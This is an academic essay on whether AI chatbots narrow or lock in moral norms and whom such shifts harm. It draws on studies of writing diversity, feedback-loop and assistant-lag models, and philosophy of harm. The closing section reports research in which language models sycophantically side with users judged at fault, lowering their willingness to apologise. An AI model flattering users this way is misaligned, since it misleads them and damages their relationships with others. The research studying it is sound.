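The best evidence that AI makes people's output more alike concerns writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work on 24 August 2026, according to the publisher's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

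Sourati and colleagues first looked at Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward. They scored the complexity of each text and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month. After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three collections. In the abstracts, it had already been falling, but it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. In the local news, it dropped immediately, which seems too soon for reporters to have changed how they write.

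They also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written predicted later changes in the variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for the news. The Reddit result relies on lags of up to 20 months, but the data end only 24 months after ChatGPT's release, so the result is less secure than its p-value of 0.002 suggests.

Press reports quote a fall of 21 to 50 per cent in the variance of writing complexity. That figure comes from an experiment, not from these trends. Sourati and colleagues had three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The main comparisons used two different instructions, and the variance fell significantly in 10 of 12 cases, though in one of those by only about 18 per cent. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose. Newer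 models may behave differently.

The rewriting changed style much more than content. Of the rewritten texts, 87 per cent scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 means identical. If someone writes that families should hide a terminal diagnosis, the rewritten version will probably still say so, but in prose more like everyone else's.

One of their results bears indirectly on moral norms. They trained classifiers to guess writers' traits, including moral values, from their texts. On rewritten texts, the classifiers' accuracy score for moral values fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and they tended to rate writers' moral concerns as stronger than the writers had reported. The researchers didn't test human readers, but if readers make the same mistake, polished writing could make a population look more united in its morals than it is, and that false impression could itself help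 shift a norm.

The earlier review by Sourati and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* covers perspectives and ways of reasoning as well as style. In one experiment it discusses, Indians who used AI suggestions to write about topics such as food produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer references to local rituals. In another, people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas were more alike.

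This is closer to a change in norms, but an essay about food written with an assistant doesn't show what its author expects of her neighbours. USC Dornsife, part of the researchers' university, says in a news article that cognitive diversity is shrinking worldwide. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since the review lists the long-term effects of relying on chatbots among its open questions. Most of this research measures style and expression, and none of it shows that people have converged on the same moral norms.

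### Old evidence counted again

Convergence is more serious if people can't undo it. In value lock-in, current values are so entrenched that later correction becomes unlikely. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots could cause this through a feedback loop in which models influence people's views and developers then train new models on those views.

In the model, $n$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making her own noisy observations. In every round, the AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and people combine that report with their own observations. They mistakenly treat the report as new information, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier.

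Let $\tau_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and $\tau_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If everyone reports one unit of confidence, the AI adds them up to $n\tau_1$, and each person then takes back $n\tau_1\tau_2$. When this product is below 1, old evidence loses weight with each trip around the loop, and people converge on the truth. When

$$n\,\tau_1\tau_2 > 1,$$

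old evidence grows with every trip and eventually swamps anything people observe for themselves. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues warn against applying the formula directly to millions of users, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

They prove that above the threshold, the group never settles on exactly the true value. The error may be small, though, because the quantity is continuous and the theorem doesn't establish how far off the group will be. If many people contributed good observations early on, the group could get stuck quite close to the truth. Being stuck would still become a serious problem if the best answer later changed.

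Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and kept the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts are usually far apart in the tree.

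The first hypothesis was that the concepts in users' messages would become less diverse over time. This was true for GPT-4 users but not for GPT-3.5 users, whose messages about values became more diverse. The second hypothesis was that diversity would start to fall faster whenever a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaced the old one. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three testable version changes.

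The study followed the most active 1 per cent of users to check whether individuals had changed, rather than the mix of users. All six versions of this test pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

A sudden shift in a trend when a model is updated is better evidence of AI influence than a gradual one, since most other influences change smoothly. But a new version can differ in its abilities and habits as well as its training data, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why diversity drops and call the evidence early. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to their values, since a religious person might ask only about tax law for a month, and it is a poor guide to what people expect of each other.

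### Falling behind a moving target

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, researchers at Google DeepMind, model personal assistants that learn what their users value. Such an assistant can hold people back without pushing them all towards the same view, just by reflecting what they used to think.

In the model, $V_t$ stands for a user's values at step $t$, $M_t$ for the assistant's picture of them, and $E_t$ for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. The assistant updates its picture at a rate $\lambda$:

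$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The user learns from experience at a rate $w$, and the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength $\alpha$:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + w(E_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t)$$

The full model also includes a pull towards the average of her friends' values and some random exploration, which we can leave out for now.

Suppose better prognoses and treatments keep changing the best norm about telling dying patients, so that $E$ moves by a constant amount $v$ at each step. After a while the user and her assistant move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. Call the assistant's distance behind the user $g$ and the user's distance behind the best norm $L$. The assistant moves by $\lambda g$ per step, and this has to equal $v$, so $g = v/\lambda$. Experience moves the user forward by $wL$ while the assistant holds her back by $\alpha g$, so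 $wL - \alpha g = v$. Solving for $L$ gives

$$L = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result from the continuous version of these equations. Without an assistant, the lag would be $v/w$. The assistant multiplies this by $1 + \alpha/\lambda$, so the lag grows when the assistant has more influence and when it is slower to update. Dividing $L$ by $v$ shows how out of date the user's values are, here with their default learning rate of $w = 0.05$:

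| Assistant's influence ($\alpha$) | Assistant's updating rate ($\lambda$) | How far the user lags |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 20 steps |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 520 steps |

The user would hardly notice the assistant holding her back. The gap between her and her assistant, $v/\lambda$, doesn't depend on how much influence the assistant has, so an assistant that holds her back a great deal seems to match her values as well as one that barely affects her. In the model, people use an assistant less when it misrepresents their values, but at the default settings the gap is so small that she would still use it more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

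In the basic model this is only a delay, though they also describe it as value lock-in. If the best norm stops moving, both the user and the assistant eventually reach it. In one simulation, a population with strongly influential assistants seems stuck after a sudden change in conditions, but the run ends 120 steps after the change. With the other settings at their default values, the equations imply that people would still have over a third of the way to go at that point, but would eventually reach the best norm.

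The delay can get worse if institutions follow public opinion, because then the best norm itself depends partly on what people already value. For example, hospitals might design their care around what most families do. Tomašev and colleagues add a rate $\kappa$ at which conditions adjust to people's average values. If outside forces alone would change the best norm at speed $v_0$, it actually changes at

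$$\frac{v_0}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

When $\kappa = w$, the speed is $v_0/2$ without assistants and $v_0/3$ with the default assistants. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduces the speed to $v_0/7$.

The model also covers convergence. Suppose one community does best with a norm at +1 and another with a norm at −1. If people mostly learn from experience, each community finds its own best norm. If they mostly imitate each other across communities, both end up near 0, which suits neither. A norm that is better on average can therefore be worse for every community that adopts it. Tomašev and colleagues find a similar effect when all assistants follow one set of values chosen by a developer, even if the communities have little contact.

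The model has no data on real users, and its steps don't correspond to any length of time. More importantly, it assumes that there is a best set of norms and that people move towards it with experience. It can't identify those norms, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish adaptive change from harmful change. If the "best" values in the model are only the ones that help people get along in a society that is turning against a minority, an assistant that keeps its user 120 steps behind is protecting that minority.

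This also limits their proposed remedy, an assistant that reduces its influence when its user falls far behind. To measure how far behind the user is, the assistant would have to know which norms are best, and if it knew that, there would be little left to discover. They say it would have to rely on indirect signals in practice. Updating faster is easier, because the assistant only needs to know what its user thinks now.

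### Consensus or progress

Developers may not be able to avoid these problems by choosing the right values at the start. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue that this choice is a dilemma, because building in either today's moral consensus or more progressive values can impede moral progress.

They deliberately use a modest definition of progress, under which a change in values counts if it makes catastrophic suffering substantially less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They think current environmental norms urgently need to change in this way.

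If developers build the moral consensus into AI, people will sometimes follow a machine when they might otherwise have listened to a reformer. Kenward and Sinclair compare this with "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants survive partly because later law builds on them. A machine that repeats ordinary standards can also reassure people who claim to care about the climate but would rather not change how they live.

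The DeepMind equations give a rough idea of how this could work. If an assistant never updates ($\lambda = 0$), its user moves at only $w/(\alpha + w)$ of the best norm's speed. With the default values that is one third, so she falls further behind with every step.

Kenward and Sinclair see a political problem and a psychological one with building in progressive values instead of prevailing ones. The political problem is legitimacy, because a developer who reflects prevailing norms can claim some democratic support, while one who picks a particular improvement imposes the views of a few people. The psychological problem is that people often resent those who seem to take the moral high ground, and discount the opinions of outsiders. A machine can't win them over by setting an example or making a sacrifice, as human reformers do. Kenward and Sinclair expected machines to have only the least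 effective methods of persuasion, such as giving sensible reasons.

They wrote this before ChatGPT, and they knew of no research that directly tested whether people would resent moral advice from machines in this way. The psychological problem now looks less serious. The conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs relied on evidence and reasons, and Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot could change people's moral ratings. But this makes the political problem worse, because it matters more whose version of progress machines promote if they can persuade people.

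A developer can also ease the dilemma by building a chatbot that presents the consensus along with the best arguments against it, so that reformers reach more people. The developer would still have influence, because someone has to choose which arguments to include. But users would at least hear disagreement that a chatbot giving only the consensus answer would leave out.

### When convergence would be safe

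The agreement on slavery shows what makes convergence safe. Enslaved people, religious campaigners and secular philosophers came to oppose slavery for different reasons and in different countries, often against powerful interests. That makes their agreement much stronger evidence that slavery is wrong than if the same number of people had repeated one adviser. The norm also doesn't depend on local conditions, since slavery harms the enslaved in every community. And if the abolitionists had been wrong, ending slavery by mistake would still have been far less terrible than keeping it by mistake.

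A norm that spreads through chatbots could meet the same standards, but its popularity wouldn't show that it did. One check is whether people who rarely use chatbots are moving toward the same norm for their own reasons, rather than copying people who use them often. Another is whether systems from different developers agree, though their agreement is weaker evidence if the developers trained them on much the same text, because the systems will then tend to make the same errors.

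It also matters whether people could still find out that they were wrong. Some families would have to be free to keep a terminal diagnosis from a relative who has said she doesn't want to know, without their neighbours treating them as cruel. Hospices would need to record how such patients fared, and chatbots would have to mention the results and change their advice if those patients did better. Convergence on telling patients the diagnosis would then be fairly safe, even if chatbots had started it. Where an experiment would need victims, as with slavery or torture, the exceptions are not worth keeping, and people have to rely on open argument and the records of the past to discover their mistakes.

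## Who, if anyone, is harmed?

A norm shift can reduce variety, or make agreement less informative, without leaving anyone in particular worse off. But people who call a shift harmful usually mean that it has hurt someone, and they should be able to say who.

Suppose people in some country expect their colleagues to speak up when somebody mocks a coworker's accent. Then many of them start asking a chatbot how to handle tense moments at work. It advises them to stay calm, say nothing in front of the others and perhaps raise the matter privately later. Most never raise it. After a few years, hardly anyone expects a colleague to object, and mockery is more common. Suppose also that neither change would have happened without the chatbot.

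*Beyond the individual* (Smuha 2021) adopts the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs her. Either part can occur without the other. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery is worse off, but nobody has wronged him. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs her, even if she never finds out and is no worse off. It is clearer to use "harm" for leaving someone worse off and "wrong" for violating a claim she has on others, because the two call for different remedies.

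### Users and the people they used to defend

It isn't obvious that the users have lost anything. They avoid some unpleasant scenes, and their careers may go more smoothly. Arguably, they have also become more cowardly, which is bad for them whether they notice or not. Plato's Socrates argued that doing injustice damages a person more than suffering it. Feinberg disagreed in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he held that a worse character harms a person only if it sets back one of her interests, which can include an interest in being good. By that test, becoming more cowardly harms only the users who wanted to be people who stand up for others.

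The chatbot's maker would have wronged the users if it had undermined their self-determination, for instance by secretly training the chatbot to discourage confrontation.

The people with accents are the clearest victims. They hear more insults, nobody takes their side, and some stop speaking in meetings. They are worse off, and the colleagues who mock them also wrong them. Some of them may say they don't mind, but that could be an adaptive preference, meaning they have come to accept the treatment because they see no way to change it. The company's share of the blame is a separate question, which depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the effects of its advice.

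A norm can protect people who have no right to its protection. The norm that wives should obey their husbands benefited husbands, and many of them lost comfort and authority as it weakened. They were worse off, but nobody wronged them, since they had no right to be obeyed. On Feinberg's definition, they were therefore not harmed. The comparative account counts their loss as a harm, but one that justice required. Either way, a critic of a norm shift has to show more than that it left someone worse off.

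### People who never used the system

The chatbot has made one employee, Asha, worse off even though she has never used a chatbot. She still objects when she hears a colleague mocked. Her workmates would once have backed her up, but now they stay silent, and her manager calls her confrontational in her performance review.

Asha can't protect herself by refusing to use the product, and nobody asked for her consent. Smuha points out a similar gap in data protection law. A person can consent to a company's use of her data, but her consent doesn't protect other people whom that use may harm. Smuha calls this the egocentrism problem: individuals may give up a protection for personal gain, which also makes it harder for others to act on their behalf. She also describes a knowledge gap problem, where people often don't know or can't prove that an AI system has affected them, and a threshold problem,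 where a loss may seem too small to justify a complaint. Asha faces both. Her loss is one bad review, and she would have to show that she got it because a chatbot she never used had changed her colleagues' expectations.

Non-users don't have a complaint every time other people change their habits, though. A man who loves getting handwritten letters loses something when his friends start sending generated ones, but they never owed him handwriting. Asha has a stronger complaint because the norm she relied on protected people from humiliation, and because she is worse off for doing what everybody ought to do.

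### Speakers of minority varieties

If chatbot prose became the standard for good writing, people who speak a regional dialect, or write Indian or Nigerian English, could be harmed. For example, an applicant might be turned down for a job in 2030 because of a letter that would have seemed good in 2020.

The employer could also wrong her without harming her. Suppose he takes her less seriously because of her dialect but hires her anyway because nobody else applied. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts they need to understand or explain what is happening to them. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, women found it hard to say what was wrong with the way men at work treated them.

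In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) argues that language models could take such concepts away from people who already have them. He calls this generative hermeneutical erasure. Models learn mostly from Western text, so they present Western ways of making sense of life as if they were objective and seldom mention rarer ideas. As people come to rely on chatbots for learning and advice, Mollema expects them to lose the ideas that chatbots leave out.

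Mollema's main example, which he labels hypothetical, comes from the Akan people of Ghana, who explain parts of human life with concepts such as *sunsum*, roughly an unseen principle that activates a person, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including what drives a person and how fatherhood shapes children, and none of the answers mentioned the Akan concepts. He argues that ChatGPT doesn't use these concepts in its own reasoning, even though it can define them when asked.

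Mollema also cites research by Atari and colleagues in which people and ChatGPT chose which two of three things belong together, such as bread, lettuce and an oven. ChatGPT tended to pair things by category, bread with lettuce, as people in rich Western countries do. People elsewhere more often paired them by function, bread with the oven.

This evidence shows what models produce, but not whether people have suffered erasure. To show that, a researcher would need records of how often Akan speakers used *sunsum* in conversation, sermons and radio programmes before chatbots arrived, and how often they use it now. She would also have to estimate the causal baseline, perhaps from places that chatbots reached late, because schools, churches and television were changing how Ghanaians talk long before 2022. Finally, she would have to show that people had become less able to explain some of their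 experiences. If they had found another word for the same idea, or decided after some thought that they no longer believed in *sunsum*, there would be less variety but no injustice.

An easier first step would be to put the four questions to several chatbots in Twi, a variety of the Akan language. This would test, for the Akan concepts, Mollema's argument that models keep their Western style of thinking even in less common languages. His theory fits another of his examples less well. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, it declined to answer. That looks like deliberate censorship, which has a different cause from the neglect of rare ideas and needs a different remedy.

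In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) worries about the loss of what the philosopher José Medina calls epistemic friction, the productive tension between people who see things differently. Members of marginalised groups often notice that the usual way of describing a situation doesn't match their experience of it. The clash can make others aware of something they had missed. Ramsoomair argues that chatbots smooth over such clashes, so fewer people stop to ask what the other person meant.

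An employee might write an angry message to his manager about the jokes people make when he speaks. If a chatbot rewrites it as a polite request for "more inclusive communication", the manager might agree without ever learning what anyone said. The employee is still mocked, and the manager misses a chance to find out how his own team behaves.

But the same smoothing can help. The manager might have dismissed the angry message as a rant, especially if he was already prejudiced against people who write like that. Ramsoomair is also concerned about credibility, and a polished message may make its writer more credible even as it conveys less of his complaint. An experiment could measure both effects by having employees with a real grievance write to managers with or without a chatbot's help. The managers would say how seriously they took the complaint and explain it in their own words, and the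 employees would judge whether the managers had understood it. The nearest evidence so far is the experiment in which AI suggestions made Indians' essays more like Americans', but it didn't measure what readers understood.

### Many people who each do almost nothing

Each colleague who stopped objecting can offer the excuse that one more voice would have changed nothing, since dozens of others were keeping quiet too. If every one of them is correct, the people with accents have been seriously harmed even though nobody harmed them.

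Derek Parfit invented a well-known version of this puzzle, called the harmless torturers. In Nefsky's version, from *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and a thousand people each turn the dial up by one notch. No single notch makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end he is in agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have been in just as much pain if she had not turned the dial.

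Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set if it makes no difference to the harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz has an answer for people who share a project. If two friends go on a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other bears some responsibility, because they were picnicking together. But drivers who warm the climate don't share a project, and neither do people who separately ask a chatbot for advice. Nefsky also doubts that taking part in a project shows that someone acted wrongly if her act couldn't have helped cause the harm.

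In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) replies that each act might make a difference. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but one in every 25 causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should therefore expect her purchase to make one more chicken suffer, on average. Kagan treats overfishing the same way. If too many villagers take an extra fish, the stock falls too low to renew itself and crashes.

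A norm could crash like a fish stock. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and people object to mockery only because they expect support. If fewer than 300 are willing to object next year, they will find themselves alone too often and give up, and 10,000 extra insults will follow. Tom is wondering whether to stop objecting. He has no idea how many others will go on, and considers every total from 300 to 799, including himself, equally likely. His silence destroys the norm only if the total is exactly 300, which has a probability of 1 in 500. The expected cost of his silence is

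$$\frac{1}{500} \times 10{,}000 = 20 \text{ insults.}$$

Tom will almost certainly make no difference, but 20 insults are a lot to risk for the sake of avoiding an awkward moment.

The result depends on how much he knows. Kagan accepts that a customer who knows that 66 other people will buy a chicken that day can buy the 67th without adding to any animal's suffering. Budolfson argues against relying on expected consequences in this way, because supply chains contain slack and people can often tell that they are unlikely to be near a threshold. The same goes for norms. If Tom has a best guess about next year's total, and his uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, his silence costs much less when the norm looks healthy:

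| Tom's best guess | Chance that the total is exactly 300 | Expected extra insults |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 125 | 80 |
| 400 | about 1 in 930 | 11 |
| 500 | about 1 in 370,000 | 0.03 |

Kagan's argument therefore gives people a strong reason to support a struggling norm but almost none to support a secure one. This is awkward because a secure norm can become a struggling one if many people withhold support for that reason at the same time.

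Kagan argues that the reasoning about chickens also applies to the torturers, because at least one notch must make a difference to how the victim feels, even though none seems to. With the dial at zero, the victim says he is not in pain. If no notch changed how he felt, he would give the same answer after every notch, including the thousandth. But by then he is in agony, so at least one notch must have felt different. The change might be slight, perhaps only a little hesitation before he says no. Each torturer therefore risks turning a notch that makes a difference.

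In her 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky objected that harm can build up without any sharp point at which one more act triggers it. A fish stock may go from healthy to doomed with no clear boundary between the two, just as a heap of sand gradually stops being a heap as someone removes grains. If so, nobody has even a small chance of catching the one fish that dooms the stock.

She is probably right about norms in one respect, since it would be strange if 300 people kept a norm alive and 299 did not. But the number of insults isn't vague. There will be a definite number if Tom keeps objecting and a definite number if he stops, and he can ask how much he should expect the two to differ. Her objection is harder to answer for losses that people feel but can't count, such as being less at ease in meetings.

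The puzzle matters less for AI than it might seem, because the company that designed the chatbot can't claim that its decision made no difference, even if Tom and each of the chatbot's users can. If 700 employees would have objected and the chatbot persuades 450 of them to keep quiet, one design decision has reduced the number who object to 250.

But a company can cause many people a small loss each. In another of Kagan's examples, thousands of factories pollute the air so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from each. A chatbot that made millions of condolence letters slightly less comforting would resemble one of these factories. If the bereaved feel a little lonelier as a result, the total harm could be large, even though each person's loss is too small to sue over. If nobody feels any different, Kagan would deny there is any extra suffering to add up, since he can't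 make sense of pain that is worse without feeling worse.

### People who do not exist yet

A norm that weakens in 2026 may still be weak in 2126, when nearly everyone who lives with the result will have been born after the change. Parfit found a problem with saying that the change harms them. Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large social change affects who meets whom and when they have children. If people ask chatbots about dating and marriage, before long most babies born will be people who would never have existed without chatbots.

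In Parfit's example, a community decides to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But those who live worse would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources, because other people would have been born instead. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has not made any of them worse off. Yet it still seems clearly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that this conflicts with the appealing idea that whatever is bad must be bad for someone.

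The same argument applies to norms. Lena, born in 2090, speaks with an accent, and her colleagues make fun of it. Without chatbots, her great-grandparents would probably never have met. If she is glad to be alive, she can't say she would have been better off if nobody had released chatbots.

However, the argument assumes that the choice makes nobody else worse off. That is roughly true of Parfit's community, where the suffering starts after two centuries, but a norm shift affects people who already exist and would have existed anyway. Asha and the colleagues she defends were adults when the chatbot arrived, and a child born in 2020 may have to work under the new norm until 2090. Critics can base their objection on harm to these people without solving any puzzle about identity.

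A norm also differs from a natural resource because people have to keep it going. Oil burned in 2026 is gone, but a norm of silence survives until 2120 only if people go on being silent. By the time Lena starts work, her country has had years since her conception to restore the old norm, and companies have released new chatbots. Those later decisions can't affect whether she exists, so they can make her worse off in the ordinary way. The non-identity problem blocks only her complaint about decisions made before her conception. It would be more serious under value lock-in, when only the early decisions count.

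Philosophers disagree about those early decisions. Some accept that the decisions wrong nobody and are not wrong. Others compare whole futures by how well people fare in them, whoever those people are, so that a future with less mockery is better even if it contains different people. The simplest version adds up everyone's well-being, but it can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A third group holds that a decision can wrong or harm a person without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. This seems most plausible when the decision directly violates one of her rights, but a company that gave bad advice about office manners 64 years before her birth has hardly violated her rights.

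### Can a community be harmed?

Some people think that a society itself, and not only the individuals in it, suffers when its shared morality changes. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended this view in a 1959 lecture, two years after a government committee recommended decriminalizing private sex between consenting men. Devlin argued that shared ideas about right and wrong hold a society together, and that a society without them falls apart. He concluded that the law may suppress vice for the same reason it suppresses treason. He later explained that he thought any breach of morality could endanger society, not that every breach did, and that no breach was therefore beyond the law's reach in principle.

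The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). If Devlin meant that societies collapse when their sexual morality loosens, he needed evidence, and Hart thought he had no more than the emperor Justinian had for believing that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin meant that a society is identical to its present morality, then any moral change would end one society and start another. That would be true only by definition and wouldn't show that anyone had lost anything. Hart compared moral change to a peaceful change of constitution, which a society can survive and even benefit from.

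Hart seems to have been right about the case he and Devlin were arguing over. England and Wales legalised sex between men in private in 1967, and society did not disintegrate. But Hart accepted that no society could survive without some rules against violence, theft and deception. A chatbot that persuaded people that promises don't matter could therefore injure a society in something like Devlin's sense, because people could no longer make plans together. The norm about accents is different, because a country can survive for centuries while its citizens humiliate one another. That is a good reason not to make a society's survival the test of harm.

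Hart's comparison also suggests how a community could be wronged without being harmed. If a foreign power secretly rewrote a country's constitution, the citizens could object even if the new one was better, because the constitution was theirs to change. A community might have a similar complaint against a company that settled a question of manners or morals for it. The complaint would belong to its members jointly, since no member is entitled to decide alone what the others expect of each other.

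Charles Taylor gives a different reason for thinking that a loss can belong to a community. His essay *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990) contrasts culture with public goods such as a dam. A dam protects either a whole valley or nobody, but its value is still just the protection it gives each household. Taylor thinks the value of a culture can't be divided this way. For example, two people can be on terms of frank equality only if they both understand that they are, and only within a wider culture where such a relationship makes sense. The culture is more than a tool for producing good experiences, because those experiences would not be what they are without it.

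A sincere apology is arguably a good of this kind. If nobody expects an apology to take any effort, one person can't restore the old practice by writing hers by hand, because the recipient may just find the handwriting odd. On Taylor's account, such a loss is easy to overlook because the practice can't be divided into individual shares, so an economist can't measure its value by asking each person what she would pay for hers.

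It doesn't follow that the community is a victim in addition to its members. Even if people can enjoy a good only together, they can still be the ones who benefit from it. If apologies lost their meaning but everyone's relationships went as well as before, it would be hard to say how the community had been harmed. Taylor would probably reply that this again treats the culture like a dam, as valuable only for what it does for individuals. The dispute is about whether anything can have value without being good for someone, and examples about apologies won't settle it.

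Smuha is more interested in what the law should do. She distinguishes individual harm from collective harm, which is the sum of similar harms to members of a group, and from societal harm, which thwarts an interest of society at large. When the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour, each person it misidentifies suffers individual harm, and together they suffer collective harm. But everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not the system scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the system does societal harm by damaging that interest. Her other examples of societal harm are voter manipulation, which damages democracy, and opaque decisions by officials, which damage the rule of law.

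She describes the interest in equality as one that individuals share, so it is not clear that societal harm goes beyond harm to individuals in the way Taylor's view requires. Her practical argument doesn't depend on settling this question. European law mostly relies on individuals who can show that someone has infringed their rights or damaged their interests, and an injury shared by everyone may not give any one person enough of a case. She recommends borrowing from environmental law, where polluted rivers raise the same problem. Environmental law provides for impact assessments that the public can comment on, independent monitoring, and rights to information and access to the courts that don't depend on proof of personal harm.

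Smuha's 2021 paper does not discuss chatbots or shared norms, but its proposal for monitoring suits them well. Asha could never find out on her own whether a chatbot had changed what her colleagues expect of each other, but a public body that regularly surveyed such expectations might. It would still need a way to decide which changes count as harms, because a society also has an interest in being able to change its norms.

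### Evils without victims

In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), Feinberg considers evils that give nobody a grievance. He calls some of them free-floating because they are not connected to anyone's well-being. His examples include the extinction of a species and the pointless squashing of a beetle in the wild. He thinks these can be real evils, but he is very reluctant to let the criminal law punish people for them.

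A norm shift could be an evil of this sort. In one valley, for example, people who meet on the road have always exchanged a four-line greeting in the local dialect. They start asking a chatbot to help with their messages, pick up its brisker manner, and within 30 years just say hello. Nobody deceived them, everyone is as friendly as before, the old people didn't mind, and the young have never heard the greeting. It seems reasonable to regret this, though it's hard to name anyone who is worse off.

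Anyone who thinks that Parfit's community was wrong to use up its resources already accepts that something can be bad without being worse for anyone, unless they believe that a decision can harm people without making them worse off. If they do accept this, they can't call the regret confused just because there is no victim. The valley is a weaker case, though, because it has lost only a few lines of verse, while Parfit's community leaves people living much worse lives than others could have lived in their place.

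Regret alone is also poor evidence of an evil. Feinberg's list of supposed free-floating evils includes breaches of taboos and of conventional sexual morality. Many people in 1959 sincerely regretted that such things went on in private, but their regret didn't show that anything bad was happening. Someone who mourns the greeting should be able to say what was good about it, such as that it was beautiful or took 200 years to develop, and not just that she was used to it.

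Victims are also easy to overlook. Perhaps one old widower in the valley spoke to people only when they exchanged the greeting, which was long enough to turn into a conversation. He would have lost something that mattered to him, and a neighbour who knew that would have a reason to stop and talk. If there is nobody like him, the people who regret the change can record the greeting and teach it to anyone who wants to learn, but they can't fairly accuse their neighbours or the chatbot's maker of harming anyone.

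## How do these tests sort particular cases?

Most of the norm shifts discussed so far were invented, so the facts could be fixed in advance. The same questions can be applied to four real studies, which leave some of the facts open: whether AI caused the change, whether the change was drift, which baseline the comparison uses, whether the new norm is better, how people came to change, and who loses. Three of the studies concern apologies, the treatment of people with bad reputations, and the English of Indian writers. The fourth concerns a change in donations to charity that looks like an improvement.

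### Apologising after a quarrel

Many people ask a chatbot who was right in an argument. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

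That figure partly reflects the choice of posts. The researchers kept only the posts where readers blamed the writer, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the readers would look too kind. But on general requests for advice, the models also approved of people's actions more often than human advisers did. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. In an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that these answers probably reflect prevailing American norms.

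The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel adapted from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a candid chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale.

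| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or from AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, willingness to repair was about 10 per cent lower with the flattering chatbot (roughly 4.4 instead of 4.9). The reply's style made no significant difference in the first experiment, and neither did its supposed author in the second.

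These results show that flattering and candid replies have different effects, but not how either compares with using no AI, because the experiments compared only the two kinds of reply. The candid replies may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own, in which case the flattering ones did less damage than the table suggests.

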